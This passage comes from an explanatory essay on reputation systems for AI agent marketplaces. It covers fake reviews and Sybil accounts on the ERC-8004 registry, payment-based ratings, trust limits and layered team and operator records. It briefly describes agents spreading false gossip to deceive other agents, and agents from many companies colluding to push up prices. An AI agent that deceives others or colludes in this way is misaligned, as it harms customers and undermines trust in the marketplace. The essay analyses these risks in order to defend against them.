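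The system forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. On each blockchain, fewer than 2% of reviews cited a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made a payment of the usual kind during the study. At Base prices, the 17 fake reports in the cheating example would cost less than five cents.

The registry also accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

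Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source. This is good evidence of coordination but not proof, because unrelated people can also share a source. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

The standard does warn that simple averages are easy to fake, and it relies on other services to filter the reviews. But filtering cannot do much for an agent whose reviews are nearly all fake. Little money was at stake, since the median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it. That limits the harm, but it is not reassuring that people or their software manipulated scores on this scale for so little.

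ERC-8004 identities are tokens that owners can transfer, so the trade in names that Tadelis describes could happen with them. Customers can see a transfer on the public ledger, but not if the owner privately hands over the key to the account instead.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a real payment or task, using a median instead of an average, and making influence more expensive as the money at stake grows. They also recommend limiting influence per person or company instead of per account. This last measure would do the most to stop false identities, but it requires the identity checks that an open registry lets people avoid.

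### Payments and gossip

Real payments are harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers using 66 million payments involving AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total. The method starts with the sellers a buyer already trusts and follows payments outwards through other buyers. Fake accounts that pay only one another have no link to the buyer, so they do not count.

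In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings that 813 buyers would see cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard recommendation method. But a payment shows only that somebody bought something. An honest seller with no customers has no payments to base a rating on, so newcomers would still be at a disadvantage.

A good score also does not limit how much a customer can lose. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a network in which agents set limits on how much they will entrust to one another. A dishonest operator can create any number of false identities in its own part of the network, but these identities do not raise the limits that honest agents have set.

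Language-model agents can also use reputations without a formal score. In the game used in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents decide whether to help one another. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises the result as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read one another's messages before deciding what to do. This is encouraging for groups that form without a central rating system. But gossip about an agent is useful only while the agent keeps the same name, and an operator could easily deceive a group that readily believes gossip by using many agents to spread false reports.

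### Records with several layers

A better design would combine the records of the team, its members and its operator. The team would have its own score, stored with a list of its members and the version of each, and an identified operator would be accountable for the team. A customer could then see, for example, that a team of a planner, a checker and a payer had made 2 errors in 1,000 payments, that the operator had changed the checker's model last week, and how the operator's other teams had performed.

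Tracking reputation at more than one level makes several kinds of cheating harder. Renaming a team achieves little if customers look up the operator, and replacing a good agent with a cheap one shows up as a new version. Operators also can't hide a bad team behind their overall average, because each team has its own score.

It is difficult to decide how much of the old record should count after a change. Suppose the team makes 3 errors in its first 50 payments with the new checker. If customers count the old record in full, the team's error rate is 5 in 1,050, or about 0.5%. If they ignore the old record, it is 6%. If they give the old record the weight of only 100 payments, it is about 2%.

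The right discount depends on how much such updates usually change a team's behaviour, which a marketplace could estimate from earlier updates. The operator should not set the discount, because it would want a large one for a bad record and a small one for a good record.

Too much detail would make the records useless. A team with three roles and five possible agent versions for each role has 125 combinations, most of which would have almost no history. Customers would have to judge a new combination largely by the records of its models and its operator. Operators may also object to publishing how they build their best teams. An auditor could keep the details private and confirm only whether the team had changed.

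The operator's part of the record depends on reliable identity checks, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have not fully solved how to link a user, a program and responsibility for what the program does. A new company can also have a clean record but no money, so its customers would reasonably ask for a deposit or insurance. Without that option, a start-up with excellent agents might lose customers to a large operator with worse ones simply because it is unknown.

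Layered records help least when agents from many companies interact only once. If agents from fifty companies push up a price together, they have no earlier record as a team that anyone could have checked, and no single operator runs them all. The marketplace could still keep a record for each operator and watch for kinds of agents that cause trouble together. It would have good reason to do so if, as in Tirole's theory, a few bad sellers could damage the reputation of everyone who trades there.
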